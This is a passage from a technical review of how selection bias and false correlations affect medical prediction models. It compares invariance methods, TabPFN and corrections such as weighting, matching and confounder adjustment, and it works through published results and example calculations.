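| IRM | Looks for a representation of patients for which one final classifier is best in every region | 0.760 | 0.648 |
| VREx | Adds a penalty for the variance of the error between regions | 0.757 | 0.654 |
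| RVP | Adds a penalty for the standard deviation of the error between regions | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| IGA | Aligns the regions' gradients, the directions in which each would adjust the model | 0.782 | 0.618 |
| CORAL | Gives the network's internal features the same averages and covariances in every region | 0.771 | 0.654 |
| MLDG | Repeatedly sets aside a training region and favours adjustments that also help there | 0.756 | 0.656 |

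None of the seven methods consistently beat ordinary training. IGA had the highest score with sex hidden and the lowest with sex visible, and most differences are smaller than the spread across the five repeated runs. The methods did better against the invented feature at its strongest, where IRM reached 0.347 and IGA 0.400, compared with 0.305 for ordinary training, but all of these scores are worse than guessing. A penalty can also do harm when there is no shift to correct. On the original intensive-care data, strengthening the penalty lowered the AUROC in the South.

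The researchers also checked whether the models detected deaths equally well in men and women. For each model, they used the cut-off that gave the highest F1 score, which balances missed deaths against false alarms. With ordinary training, the true positive rate (the share of deaths that the model flagged) was 25 percentage points higher for men than for women when sex was hidden, and 53 points higher when it was visible. With a 53-point gap, a model that caught 80% of deaths among men would catch only 27% among women, and half of the women in the test region died. False alarms were also more common among men, by 10 points with sex hidden and 14 with sex visible.

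Across the other seven methods, the gap in true positive rate ranged from 21 to 32 points with sex hidden and from 50 to 58 with sex visible. IGA had the smallest gap in both cases, but with sex hidden its gap varied by 9 points between runs. Zhang and colleagues found no method that beat ordinary training on both fairness and overall performance. They concluded that such methods cannot overcome false links created by subsampling, which is a broad claim given that they tested two datasets with one choice of targets for each.

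### Why simulated and real shifts may differ

The seven methods did no better on real differences between hospitals. A pneumonia model trained in the ordinary way on US chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.718 on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, compared with 0.841 for a model trained on that hospital's X-rays. CORAL reached 0.756, but the ordinary model's score varied by about 0.05 between runs, and CORAL had no such advantage at recognising eight conditions at once.

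Zhang and colleagues offer several reasons why the methods sometimes helped against simulated links but not against real ones. Their simulated links were simple and extreme, and a model could often do well by ignoring just one variable. False links in real data are subtler and may involve many variables. IRM can produce a poor solution even in some artificial problems, and it may need more data than ordinary training. Theoretical work also indicates that IRM fails unless the training regions cover the range of conditions in which the model will be used. A researcher can arrange this in a simulation, but nobody knows how many hospitals it would take in practice.

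Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, suggest that the original eICU regions showed no shift because the database has so many hospitals. Almost every hospital in the test region probably has a close counterpart in the training regions. They base this on their comparison of four sources of intensive-care records, including eICU, from the US, the Netherlands and Switzerland, with 334,812 stays in total. Models trained on several sources did roughly as well on a new one as the best model trained on a single source. The researchers also tested GroupDRO, VREx, CORAL, MLDG and a fifth method, Fishr, on three outcomes, and none consistently beat ordinary training. VREx raised the AUROC for acute kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 in the Swiss data but lowered it in each of the other three sources. GroupDRO was never significantly worse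 than ordinary training and was significantly better in 2 of 12 comparisons.

### Later tests on clinical tables

These networks use hourly data, but the findings on plain tables are similar. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks, many of them clinical. One task was to predict diabetes in racial groups absent from the training data, and another was to predict death in intensive care among patients with a different type of insurance. Methods such as IRM, VREx and GroupDRO narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and new groups, but mainly by becoming less accurate on the familiar ones. No method consistently outperformed ordinary boosted trees on new groups. However, the robust methods all used neural networks, so the comparison provides little evidence about how such a penalty would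 affect trees.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, did build a version for boosted trees. They used nine databases with 400,000 patients and summarised each patient's recent readings as 100 to 200 features, such as averages, extremes and trends. Anchor regression minimises

(sum of squared errors) + (γ − 1) × (sum over databases of n × m²),

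where n is the number of rows from a database and m is the model's average error there, counting overestimates and underestimates with opposite signs. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary training, and larger values push the model towards being right on average in every database.

The gains were small. For boosted trees that predicted creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, the penalty lowered the squared error by about 1% in four databases and about 3% in a Chinese children's hospital. These figures assume a good choice of γ, which is hard to make in advance. When Londschien and colleagues chose it by leaving out one training database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the databases that differed most from the training data.

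This penalty might also do little about a false link between sex and death. If a model overestimates the risk for men and underestimates it for women, the errors can cancel out in each hospital's average, making the penalty zero. In *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023), neither anchor regression nor GroupDRO improved on ordinary least squares for predicting heart rate from 31 clinical features. The paper's own method, DRIG, did better, but the test set had only 67 observations.

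All of these methods need training data from several sources, which is partly why Rezaeimanesh and colleagues left them out of their benchmark. They argue that splitting one biased table into artificial groups would not solve the problem, because the false link would be equally strong in each group and would therefore look reliable. They did not test this, but it follows from how the methods work. They also argue that looking for stable links is informative only if at least one source shows the true relationship.

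Recent results on text contradict that stronger claim. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, 2026) subsampled three collections of texts so that a false link held for 70% of the examples in one training set and 90% in the other. Neither set showed the true relationship, and every test example contradicted the link. IRM still beat ordinary training on all three collections. Across these and six other comparisons with different kinds of false link, IRM's accuracy was 7 to 58 percentage points higher than that of ordinary training on the reversed test data and 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training set.

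IRM may have worked here and failed on the intensive-care records partly because of sample size. The text collections had at least 70,000 training examples before subsampling, while the dropping rule would leave only about 400 surviving men across the three intensive-care training regions. The strength of the links does not explain the difference, because it was similar in both experiments. In a balanced task with two categories, shares of 70% and 90% correspond to odds ratios of about 5 and 81, close to the range of 8.5 to 76 in the intensive-care training regions.

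Another possible reason is that Grunenwald and colleagues kept the categories equally common in both training sets. They point out that IRM depends on those proportions staying stable when the outcome causes the features, as when a fatal illness causes abnormal readings. The targets for men and women imply overall death rates of about 15% in the Midwest, 23% in the West and 25% in the Northeast. Repeating the experiment with the same overall death rate in every region would show whether the differences prevented IRM from detecting the false link.

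## Tests of pretrained tabular models

Methods that search for stable links need data from several hospitals. A pretrained tabular model might offer some protection even with a single hospital's table, because it also draws on what it learned from synthetic tables. In the deletion experiments, TabPFN, the best-known such model, scored highest of six classifiers on the diabetes table but did no better than guessing when sex was identical to the label. Two studies from 2026 examine its response to false links more closely.

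### How TabPFN makes a prediction

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a model trained purely on synthetic tables, although the company also offers a variant with further training on 43 real ones. The report on the newer TabPFN-3 explains how Prior Labs generates each table:

1. A program picks the number of rows and features at random and draws a causal graph, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects.
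2. It fills in the variables that have no causes with random values. It then computes every other variable from its causes and some random noise, using randomly chosen formulas.
3. It picks one variable as the label and some of the others as features.

During pretraining, the network receives a very large number of tables with some of the labels hidden and learns to predict them. Its weights are then fixed. Given a real table, it processes the labelled and new patients together and predicts the new patients' labels in one pass.

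The last step in TabPFN-3 is a weighted average of the training labels. The network compares a new patient with every labelled patient and gives more weight to the more relevant ones. If 70% of the weight fell on healthy patients and 30% on patients with diabetes, the predicted risk of diabetes would be 30%. Earlier versions compute the final probability with a small neural network instead.

Pretraining of this kind teaches the network to approximate a Bayesian calculation:

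P(y | x, D) = sum over g of P(y | x, g) × P(g | D).

Here D is the set of labelled rows and g is a process the program could have used to generate them. The prediction is an average over these processes, with more weight on those that fit the labelled rows well. The model's prior is the weight each process has before the model sees any rows, which depends on how often the program generates that process.

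### Why causal pretraining might or might not help

Liu and colleagues give reasons why the model might withstand selection bias. Because the synthetic tables come from causal models, the network may favour stable causal relationships over coincidences. Training on many different causal structures might help it cope with a new population, and averaging over many explanations should make it less likely to overfit a small or lopsided sample. *TabPFN* (2025), a statistical evaluation, provides some support for this, as the model sometimes outperformed specialised methods for prediction under covariate shift. But covariate shift changes only the mix of features, so the true risk for each kind of patient stays the same.

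The counterargument is that pretraining rewards accurate prediction of hidden labels in the same synthetic table, so any feature that improves prediction is useful, whether or not it causes the outcome. Pretraining on a causal prior therefore does not, in general, teach the network to ignore features that are merely correlated with the label.

If the labelled and unlabelled rows of each synthetic table come from the same process, TabPFN learns to predict as if new patients resemble the labelled ones. Given many selected patients, its predictions should then approach the risk among selected patients, P(Y=1 | x, S=1), as those of any flexible classifier would. Two populations with different risks can produce identical selected tables, and TabPFN would make the same predictions for both. Its prior can assign more probability to one population than the other, but the labelled rows cannot show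 whether that population is the correct one.

In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) compared ways of altering the labelled rows that pretrained tabular models read. Choosing rows according to the uncertainty of predictions consistently made the results fairer between groups.

### A feature whose link reverses

Liu and colleagues tested TabPFN on four public tables, of which only Heart is medical. Bank covers 5,000 bank customers, Law about 21,000 law students and Adult about 48,000 people in a US census. They compared TabPFN and a fine-tuned version of it with logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network, all with fixed settings. They did not include boosted trees.

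For the first test, they added an artificial feature Z to each table. In the training data, Z varied around 1 for people with a positive label and around 0 for everyone else. In the test data, its average for positives moved to −1, while the average for negatives stayed at 0. These are the accuracies after the reversal, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Heart | Bank | Law | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
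| TabPFN | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned TabPFN | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Neural network | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

TabPFN kept most of its accuracy on Heart, while logistic regression dropped to about chance. On Law, TabPFN misclassified nearly four in five people, and the random forest did much better. Liu and colleagues attribute TabPFN's drop in accuracy on Law to extreme imbalance in the dataset's labels and in attributes such as race.

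The design of the test explains much of this pattern. It shifts only the positives, towards values that indicated a negative label in training. A model that relies on Z will therefore label nearly everyone negative, and its accuracy will be close to the share of negatives in the table. About 76% of people in Adult have the negative label, so the five models' scores of 0.74 to 0.77 are what they would get by labelling nearly everyone negative. Law appears to have the opposite imbalance, since most law students in the underlying study passed the bar exam. If 90% of them are positives and a model classifies all the negatives correctly, an accuracy of 0.21 means that it identified only 12% of the positives, and the random forest's 0.56 means that it identified 51%.

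Low accuracy can also make a model look fair. A model that predicts negative for almost everyone is useless, but its share of positive predictions will differ little between groups. After the reversal on Heart, this difference was 0.07 for logistic regression and 0.25 for TabPFN.

TabPFN's score on Heart is surprisingly good, because even a perfect learner should have trouble with this test. Z depends only on the label, so its evidence adds to the evidence from the other features. If the spread of Z is a standard deviation of 0.5, Z contributes 4 × (Z − 0.5) to the log odds. For a typical positive in the reversed test set, Z is −1 and the contribution is −6, so the other features would have to favour the positive label by more than 400 to 1 to outweigh it. If the paper's 0.5 is a variance instead, the required ratio is still more than 20 to 1. A model whose response to Z levels off at extreme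 values would need somewhat less, but few clinical tables provide evidence that strong for most patients.

### Are there duplicate patients in the heart table?

The paper reports 303 patients in Heart, which matches the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988). But each biased training set in the second test has 500 rows, more than the whole table. The accuracies on unaltered data are also oddly high: 0.84 for logistic regression, 0.96 for TabPFN and 0.99 for fine-tuned TabPFN.

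A likely explanation is that the researchers used a popular copy of the table that contains most patients several times. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, matched copies of the heart data to the original and found that the most downloaded copy had 1,025 rows but only 302 distinct patients. If a developer trains on a random 70% or 80% of these rows and tests on the rest, more than nine in ten test rows will have an exact duplicate in the training data. With only 500 training rows, about four in five still would.

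TabPFN compares new patients with labelled ones, so it could find a new patient's duplicate and copy its label. Logistic regression has only one weight per feature, so it cannot memorise individual patients this way. Duplicates would also explain the result of the reversed-feature test. If the researchers generated Z separately for each row, two copies of a patient would differ in Z but match on all 13 original features, and those features would identify the right label almost with certainty.

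The accuracy of logistic regression after the reversal supports the same conclusion, but only weakly, because test sets vary by chance. *The Efficacy of Machine-Learning-Supported Smart System for Heart Disease Prediction* counts 499 rows with the negative label in the 1,025-row file. A model that labeled every row negative would have an accuracy of 499/1,025, or 0.49, the same as logistic regression scored after the reversal. In the original table of 303 patients, such a model would score about 0.54.

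Sampling the 303 patients with replacement could also produce 500 rows, and if it happened before the split, it would put copies of some patients in both the training and test sets. The paper mentions neither duplicates nor resampling, so this explanation remains an inference. The published code should show which file the researchers loaded, and rerunning the test on the 302 distinct patients would show how much of TabPFN's lead remains. Until then, the 0.87 result is poor evidence that causal pretraining protects against false links in medical data.

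### Removing 70% of a subgroup

The second test removed 70% of a chosen subgroup from the training data: women with high cholesterol in Heart, high-income middle-aged and older customers in Bank, minority students with high admission test scores in Law, and women with long working hours in Adult. The control was a random sample of the same size. Each cell below shows accuracy after training on the biased sample, then on the control.

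| Model | Heart | Bank | Law | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| Fine-tuned TabPFN | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| Neural network | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.83 |

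Most of the losses are 0.03 or less. The exception is Adult, where TabPFN lost 0.05, as much as the random forest and more than logistic regression. The neural network was also more accurate on Adult than both TabPFN models, with biased and with clean training data, although Liu and colleagues write that the TabPFN models were consistently the most accurate. TabPFN's higher accuracy on Heart and Bank also appears in the control columns, so it reflects a better classifier on those tables rather than resistance to the bias.

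The selection formula predicts these small losses. The researchers intended selection to depend on both features and the outcome, but sex, cholesterol, working hours and test scores are all features. If the rules used nothing else, selection depended only on features and created no false link that could distort TabPFN's predictions.

The Adult result does not quite fit this reading. If women with long working hours make up a tenth of the table, the model would have to misclassify an additional half of them to lower overall accuracy by 0.05 through errors on this group alone, even though 30% of the group remained in the training data. The code may therefore have used the outcome as well, at least for Adult.

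Biased training data had inconsistent effects on fairness. The researchers measured the equalized odds gap, which compares detection and false-alarm rates between groups. For TabPFN, biased data widened the gap from 0.04 to 0.08 on Heart and from 0.29 to 0.34 on Adult, but narrowed it from 0.49 to 0.18 on Bank and from 0.49 to 0.33 on Law. Liu and colleagues conclude that causal pretraining does little or nothing for fairness under this kind of selection, possibly because it cannot replace data on people missing from the training data.

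### When a feature mixes health with hospital equipment

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, used artificial data to measure how much TabPFN relies on a false signal. Their example is a hospital whose measurements contain both a patient's true state of health, C, and an error from the hospital's equipment, S. A hidden factor U, such as social background, influences both the ward where a patient is measured and the patient's recovery, Y:

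S = b × U + noise + hospital shift

Y = average of C + c × U + noise

The equipment error S predicts recovery because a hidden common cause, U, affects both, but changing the equipment would not change anyone's recovery. Predictions based on S go wrong at a new hospital, where the equipment differs. The link between S and recovery does not come from selection, but it creates the same problem for the classifier, because S predicts well only in the training data.

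Each artificial patient has ten features: three for the patient's health (C), three for the equipment error (S) multiplied by a scale factor α, and four of pure noise. By default, the model reads 300 labelled patients. The researchers then replace a new patient's S values with those of someone from another hospital, record how much the prediction changes, and do the same with C. Their main measure, the causal sensitivity ratio, is the average change from swapping S divided by the average change from swapping C. It is 0 for a model that ignores the equipment error and above 1 for a model that responds more to the equipment error than to the patient's health.

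For comparison, they used ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. They proved that its ratio in a large sample is

α² / (α² + λ) × (ρS / ρC) × (1 + λ) × κ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty, ρS and ρC measure how strongly S and C are linked to the outcome, and κ depends only on how much the hospitals differ (about 1.5 in these experiments). When α is 1, the terms with λ cancel, so a stronger penalty has no effect at all on the ratio. With ρS at 0.7 and ρC at 0.3, the formula gives 3.54, and the researchers measured 3.56.

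TabPFN had a lower ratio than ridge regression in most of the 64 combinations of α, ρS and ρC, but it did worse in 15, mainly where the false signal was strong and the true one weak. With ρS at 0.7, ρC at 0.3 and α at 1, its ratio was 5.78. A flexible model can apparently follow the stronger signal more closely than ridge regression can, whether that signal is true or false.

Adding more patients from the same hospital did not solve the problem, because it only made TabPFN rely more on whichever signal predicted better there. As the number of labelled patients rose from 16 to 512, the model's ratio rose from 3.14 to 4.95 when the false signal was strong and fell from 0.86 to 0.60 when it was weak.

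A high ratio does not always mean large errors. In the setting where TabPFN's ratio was 5.78, its typical error at new hospitals was 3.49, compared with 5.15 for ridge regression. Vlontzos and colleagues also tried adding a copy of each labelled patient with the same outcome but the S values of a patient from another hospital. These examples of S changing without the outcome changing cut TabPFN's ratio to 0.07, but its error rose slightly, to 3.54. Drawing equal numbers of labelled patients from each training hospital left the ratio at 2.17 but lowered the error to 3.18. A developer who cares about predictions at a new hospital should therefore measure the error there as well as the ratio.

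### Why TabPFN fails when a feature equals the label

The Bayesian calculation suggests why TabPFN can handle a strong false link in one test and score at chance in another. In the cdc-diabetes deletion experiment, every man in the training data had diabetes and no woman did. Suppose TabPFN considered only two explanations. One is that sex determines diabetes completely. The other is that sex is irrelevant and features such as blood pressure give each patient's actual label a probability of 75%. Each labelled row favours the first explanation by a factor of 1/0.75, or about 1.33. After 20 rows the combined factor is about 300, and after 100 rows it is about 3 trillion. A prior that favoured the second explanation by 1,000 to 1 would outweigh the evidence from 20 rows, but not from 100.

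Once TabPFN's predictions depend only on sex, it can no longer rank people of the same sex.

A single woman with diabetes in the training data would have ruled out the first explanation. The reversed-feature test includes many patients who break the pattern in this way. If the standard deviation of Z is 0.5, about 16% of the training patients have a value on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two groups. The model can learn from them that Z is unreliable and that other features help. On Heart, those features were probably close to perfect predictors because of the twins. On Law, they were much weaker, and TabPFN relied on Z.

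If this account is right, putting a few diabetic women and healthy men back into the cdc-diabetes training data should raise TabPFN's score sharply, because the model would use the other features again. The published experiments do not test this prediction.

### Which versions the studies tested

The results may not apply to current models. Liu and colleagues cite the 2025 paper on TabPFN's second version and describe its limit of about 10,000 rows, so they probably used that version. Vlontzos and colleagues cite the same paper, but they may have run the first version, because they sorted a continuous outcome into bins before prediction and only the second version can predict continuous outcomes directly. The deletion experiments predate the release of TabPFN-2.5 in November 2025, so they must have used the first or second version.

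None of these studies tested TabPFN-3, which Prior Labs released in May 2026. Its pretraining includes a new kind of synthetic task in which the rows to be predicted differ from the labelled ones, and the company shows that the model can continue a trend beyond the range of its training data. That could help with patients older or sicker than any in the table. The benefit is less clear when selection has changed the link between a feature and the outcome, since the labelled rows would still contain the wrong link. The main experiments in the TabPFN-3 report do not include a reversed feature or a deleted patient group.

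## Corrections based on how the patients were selected

A developer who knows how a false link arose can change the rows or the features before training. These methods differ mainly in how much the developer has to know.

### Weighting patients by their chance of selection

Inverse-probability weighting makes each patient in the data stand for similar people who never entered. It has three steps:

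1. Estimate each patient's chance of entering the data.
2. Give the patient a weight equal to 1 divided by that chance.
3. Train the classifier so that an error on a patient with a weight of 4 costs as much as four errors on patients with a weight of 1.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the data left out 75% of the ill patients under 50 and nobody else.

| Group | Patients in the data | Chance of entry | Weight | Weighted count |
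|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, ill | 25 | 0.25 | 4 | 100 |
| Under 50, healthy | 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| 50 and over, ill | 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 50 and over, healthy | 300 | 1 | 1 | 300 |

The weighted counts match the original population. A classifier trained on them estimates a 20% risk for patients under 50, instead of the 6% from the unweighted data, and the odds ratio for age returns to 2.67 from 10.67.

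Weighting does not replace the lost information, because the weighted count of 100 ill patients still comes from only 25 people. A 95% confidence interval for the risk in patients under 50 runs from about 14% to 27%, compared with 17% to 24% if all 500 younger patients were in the data. The estimate will also be wrong if the developer assumes the wrong chance of entry. Assuming 50% would give a weight of 2 and an estimated risk of 11%, while assuming 10% would give a weight of 10 and an estimated risk of 38%.

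The weighted estimate becomes unstable when some patients have only a small chance of entering the data. Suppose that each ill patient under 50 had a 5% chance of entry, and so a weight of 20. In more than nine out of ten samples, the data would include between 2 and 9 of these patients, and the estimated risk would be between 9% and 31%. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) also warns of large estimation errors when selection is strong and data are limited. Many developers therefore cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but leaves some of the bias in place. Capping the earlier weight of 4 at 2 would again give a risk of 11%.

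Weighting cannot help if the training data include no ill patients under 50, so it could not have corrected for the deletions in the seven public datasets.

### Estimating the chance of selection

A hospital rarely knows these chances and has to estimate them by comparing its patients with a wider population. This is unusually easy in Norway, which has registers of its whole population. *Quantifying and adjusting for selection biases* uses them to estimate each person's chance of joining a large study of parents and children. A hospital can do something similar for a study that recruits from its own patients. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* compares volunteers in a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles, with other patients in the same health system. That comparison can correct for who joined the biobank, but not for who reached the health system.

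The corrections can be large in real medical data. Only 5.5% of the nine million people invited to join UK Biobank, a British research database, took part. According to *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, weighting its participants to resemble the target population changed nearly all the associations researchers examined, and some changed sign. This does not show that a classifier trained with the weights would predict better.

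In most such comparisons, the developer knows the age and sex of people outside the data but not whether they are ill, so the weights can depend only on features. In the example, 425 of the 500 people under 50 entered the data, so each of them, ill or healthy, would get a weight of 1/0.85, or about 1.18. The weighted data would then contain about 29 ill and 471 healthy people under 50. Weighting would correct the number of people under 50 but leave their apparent risk at 6%.

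Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, simulated a medical version of this problem. Their classifier has one input, representing an electrocardiogram (ECG), and learns only from patients whom doctors chose to test. In 70% of the ill patients, the disease leaves no trace in the input, but doctors can still suspect it from another clinical sign that the classifier isn't given. When doctors test a patient with a reassuring ECG, it is usually because the patient has this sign. Many of these tested patients are therefore ill, so the classifier learns to associate a reassuring ECG with disease.

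| Training method | AUROC among untested patients |
|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 |
| Weights estimated from the classifier's input | 0.378 |
| Weights from the true chances of testing | 0.638 |
| No weights, learning only the visible form of the disease | 0.638 |

Weights based on the input alone made no difference, even with nearly 19,000 training patients in each run. Weights based on the patients' true chances of selection worked because those chances took the hidden sign into account. A hospital could approximate these chances if it recorded why doctors ordered each test, but a typical table leaves this out. Learning only the visible form of the disease doesn't require this information, but it does require labels that distinguish the two forms.

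Developers can also build the weights from the wrong probability. *Opportunistic screening data for early prediction of GDM in Northern Chinese women* describes a classifier for diabetes in pregnancy, trained on hospital data in which the disease was unusually common. The researchers calculated weights with a logistic regression and checked that its scores for cases and controls overlapped. This suggests that the scores estimated each woman's chance of having the disease rather than her chance of entering the data. If so, the weights would have made the features of ill and healthy women more alike, removing the differences a classifier needs.

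If selection depended only on age and illness, published disease rates would be enough to correct for it. A developer who knows that half the population is under 50, and that 20% of younger and 40% of older people are ill, can weight the patients to match those figures without knowing anything else about how they were selected. Many hospitals could find such rates for common diseases, but rates broken down by age, income and distance from a clinic together are much harder to find.

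### Early experiments with biased samples

Machine learning researchers began testing these corrections about two decades ago. Besides the census experiment, Zadrozny ran one on records of charity donors, making better-off donors three times as likely to enter the sample. The average donation in the selected samples was consistently too high. Weighted averages centred on the true figure of 15.62 but varied slightly more. Zadrozny argued that weighting matters more for testing a classifier than for training it, because an average score over selected data is wrong for the population even if the classifier has learned correctly.

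Two years later, Huang, Smola and colleagues introduced kernel mean matching in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*. The method weights the training patients so that their features resemble those of unlabelled patients from the target population, without estimating anyone's chance of being selected. It assumes that patients with the same features have the same risk in both groups, and that every kind of target patient appears in the training data. The table shows error rates from some of their tests on medical data, in which they biased the training data but not the test data.

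| Table | Selection depended on | No weights | True selection chances | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Features | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Diabetes | Features | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Survival after breast cancer surgery | Features | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Survival after breast cancer surgery | Outcome | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The third row shows that weighting can be unstable when the training set is small. With 90 training patients, the classifier performed worse with weights based on the true selection probabilities than with no weights.

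Kernel mean matching also helped when selection depended on the outcome, which violates its main assumption, possibly because features and outcome are correlated. If ill patients are missing, so are the feature values typical of illness, and restoring those values corrects some of the imbalance. This would help little if the missing patients had ordinary features. Neither Zadrozny nor Huang and colleagues tested selection on both a feature and the outcome, which creates a false link between the two.

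### Matching

Matching discards patients until the groups have the desired proportions. To restore the true link in the 1,000-patient example, a developer could keep all 25 ill patients under 50, 100 healthy patients under 50, 50 ill older patients and 75 healthy older patients. These 250 patients have the same proportions as the population. Matching discards the other 675, whereas weighting would use them all. Both methods require the same outside information.

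A more common form of matching needs no outside information. It keeps equal numbers of ill and healthy patients in each age group, here 25 of each under 50 and 200 of each among the older patients. Age is then unrelated to illness in the training data. But the odds ratio in the population is 2.67, so this matching removes the real effect of age along with the false one. It also fails if one group contains no ill patients.

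### Adjusting the features for a known confounder

Changing the mix of training patients leaves each patient's features as they were. Chaibub Neto and colleagues showed why this can be a problem when a confounder, such as age, affects both the disease and its symptoms. They proposed estimating how much the confounder shifts each symptom and subtracting that amount:

adjusted symptom = symptom − b × confounder.

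The developer estimates b in the training data by regressing the symptom on both the confounder and the disease. The adjusted symptom then reflects the disease and random variation, but not the confounder.

To test this, the researchers simulated a yes-or-no confounder, a yes-or-no disease and five symptoms. Both the confounder and the disease affected every symptom, by amounts drawn at random in each of 1,000 repetitions. They then selected training patients so that 90% of people with the confounder were ill, compared with 10% of people without it, a correlation of 0.8. Across nine test sets of 1,000 patients each, the correlation ranged from 0.8 to −0.8. Within each repetition, the effects on the symptoms were the same in the training and test sets.

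They trained logistic regression with symptoms adjusted in both the training and test data, with symptoms adjusted in the training data only, on matched training data, and with no correction. The classifier never received the confounder as an input. Adjusting both the training and test data gave the most stable AUROC across the nine test sets, and it did so again in a second experiment where the overall share of ill patients also changed.

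The paper presents these scores only as graphs, but a calculation with a single invented symptom shows why the result occurs. Suppose the disease and the confounder each raise the symptom by 1, and its random variation has a standard deviation of 1. The first three columns below describe the paper's test sets, and the last two give the symptom's AUROC.

| Correlation of confounder and disease | Ill, with the confounder | Ill, without it | Raw symptom | Adjusted symptom |
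|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (as in training) | 90% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| −0.2 | 40% | 60% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| −0.4 | 30% | 70% | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| −0.6 | 20% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| −0.8 | 10% | 90% | 0.55 | 0.76 |

With one symptom, training determines only the size of its weight, and any positive weight ranks patients in the same order. Matching or adjusting the training data therefore cannot change the fourth column. The confounder still affects new patients' symptoms, and only adjusting those symptoms removes its effect. With several symptoms, correcting the training data can change their relative weights and may help somewhat.

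Chaibub Neto and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear predictions. If w is the weight learned in training, the expected squared error among new patients is

Var(Y) + w² × Var(X) − 2w × Cov(X, Y).

Clean training data improve w, but the variance of the symptom X and its covariance with the disease Y still depend on how the confounder and the disease are linked among the new patients. Full adjustment removes this dependence for both quantities.

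They also tried the method on movement recordings from a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease, with age as the confounder. The classifier was a logistic regression on features that a neural network had extracted from the recordings. The researchers trained it on 2,933 examples and tested it on two sets of about 900, one with the same link between age and disease and one with the link reversed. They repeated this for 100 random splits. The AUROC fell most between the two test sets with no correction, less with matching, weighting or adjustment of the training data alone, and least by a wide margin with full adjustment. Every correction lowered the AUROC on the test set with the same link, because age had been helping the classifier. A hospital whose patients will always resemble its training data would therefore lose accuracy by adjusting.

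The method can be used without knowing each patient's chance of selection or having a sample of the target population. The developer does have to know which variables are confounders and have them recorded for every new patient, which is easy for age and sex but hard for income or frailty. Selection must also depend only on the confounders and the disease. If patients who looked sicker were more likely to enter the training data, the estimate of b could be wrong.

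Unlike weighting, the adjustment can sometimes work even when a whole group has been removed. If no diabetics under 50 remain, a regression can still estimate the effect of age on glucose from healthy people and the effect of diabetes from older people. This assumes that diabetes raises glucose equally at all ages. The adjustment would fail on the cdc-diabetes table, where the deletions made sex identical to the label.

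### Dropping the suspect feature

The simplest correction is to leave the suspect feature out of the model. A hospital only needs to know which feature to distrust. How much this worsens the model's predictions depends on how much real information the feature carries. Suppose again that a blood test is positive in 70% of ill and 20% of healthy patients at any age, and that the data are missing 75% of the ill patients under 50.

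| Training data | Inputs | AUROC in the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Selected patients | Age group and blood test | 0.74 |
| Selected patients | Blood test only | 0.75 |
| Selected patients with correct weights | Age group and blood test | 0.80 |

Dropping age helps very slightly here, because the model exaggerated the effect of age so much that including it did more harm than good. But correct weights would help far more. Without age, the model also assigns a 53% risk to everyone with a positive test, when the true risk is 47% for younger patients and 70% for older ones.

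Dropping a feature can even create an error. If the data lacked 75% of people under 50, ill and healthy alike, a model that included age would learn the right risks. A model without age would learn mostly from older patients and estimate a 66% risk for people who test positive, when their average risk in the population is 60%. This is why Zadrozny wanted the inputs to include every variable that affected selection.

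Other features can also stand in for the missing one, as height and weight probably did when researchers removed sex from the intensive-care model's inputs. The symptoms did the same in the simulation by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, and removing them too would have left no features to predict from.

### When the selection is only partly known

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, estimate how badly a finished model might do in the wider population. Some causes of selection, such as age or income, must be on record for both the patients and the population. For the other variables, the method needs only population averages and variances, which it uses to guess which of them also affected selection. It then calculates

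upper bound = average over selected patients of (weight × worst-case factor × error).

The weight corrects for the known causes. The worst-case factor assumes the least favourable values of the others.

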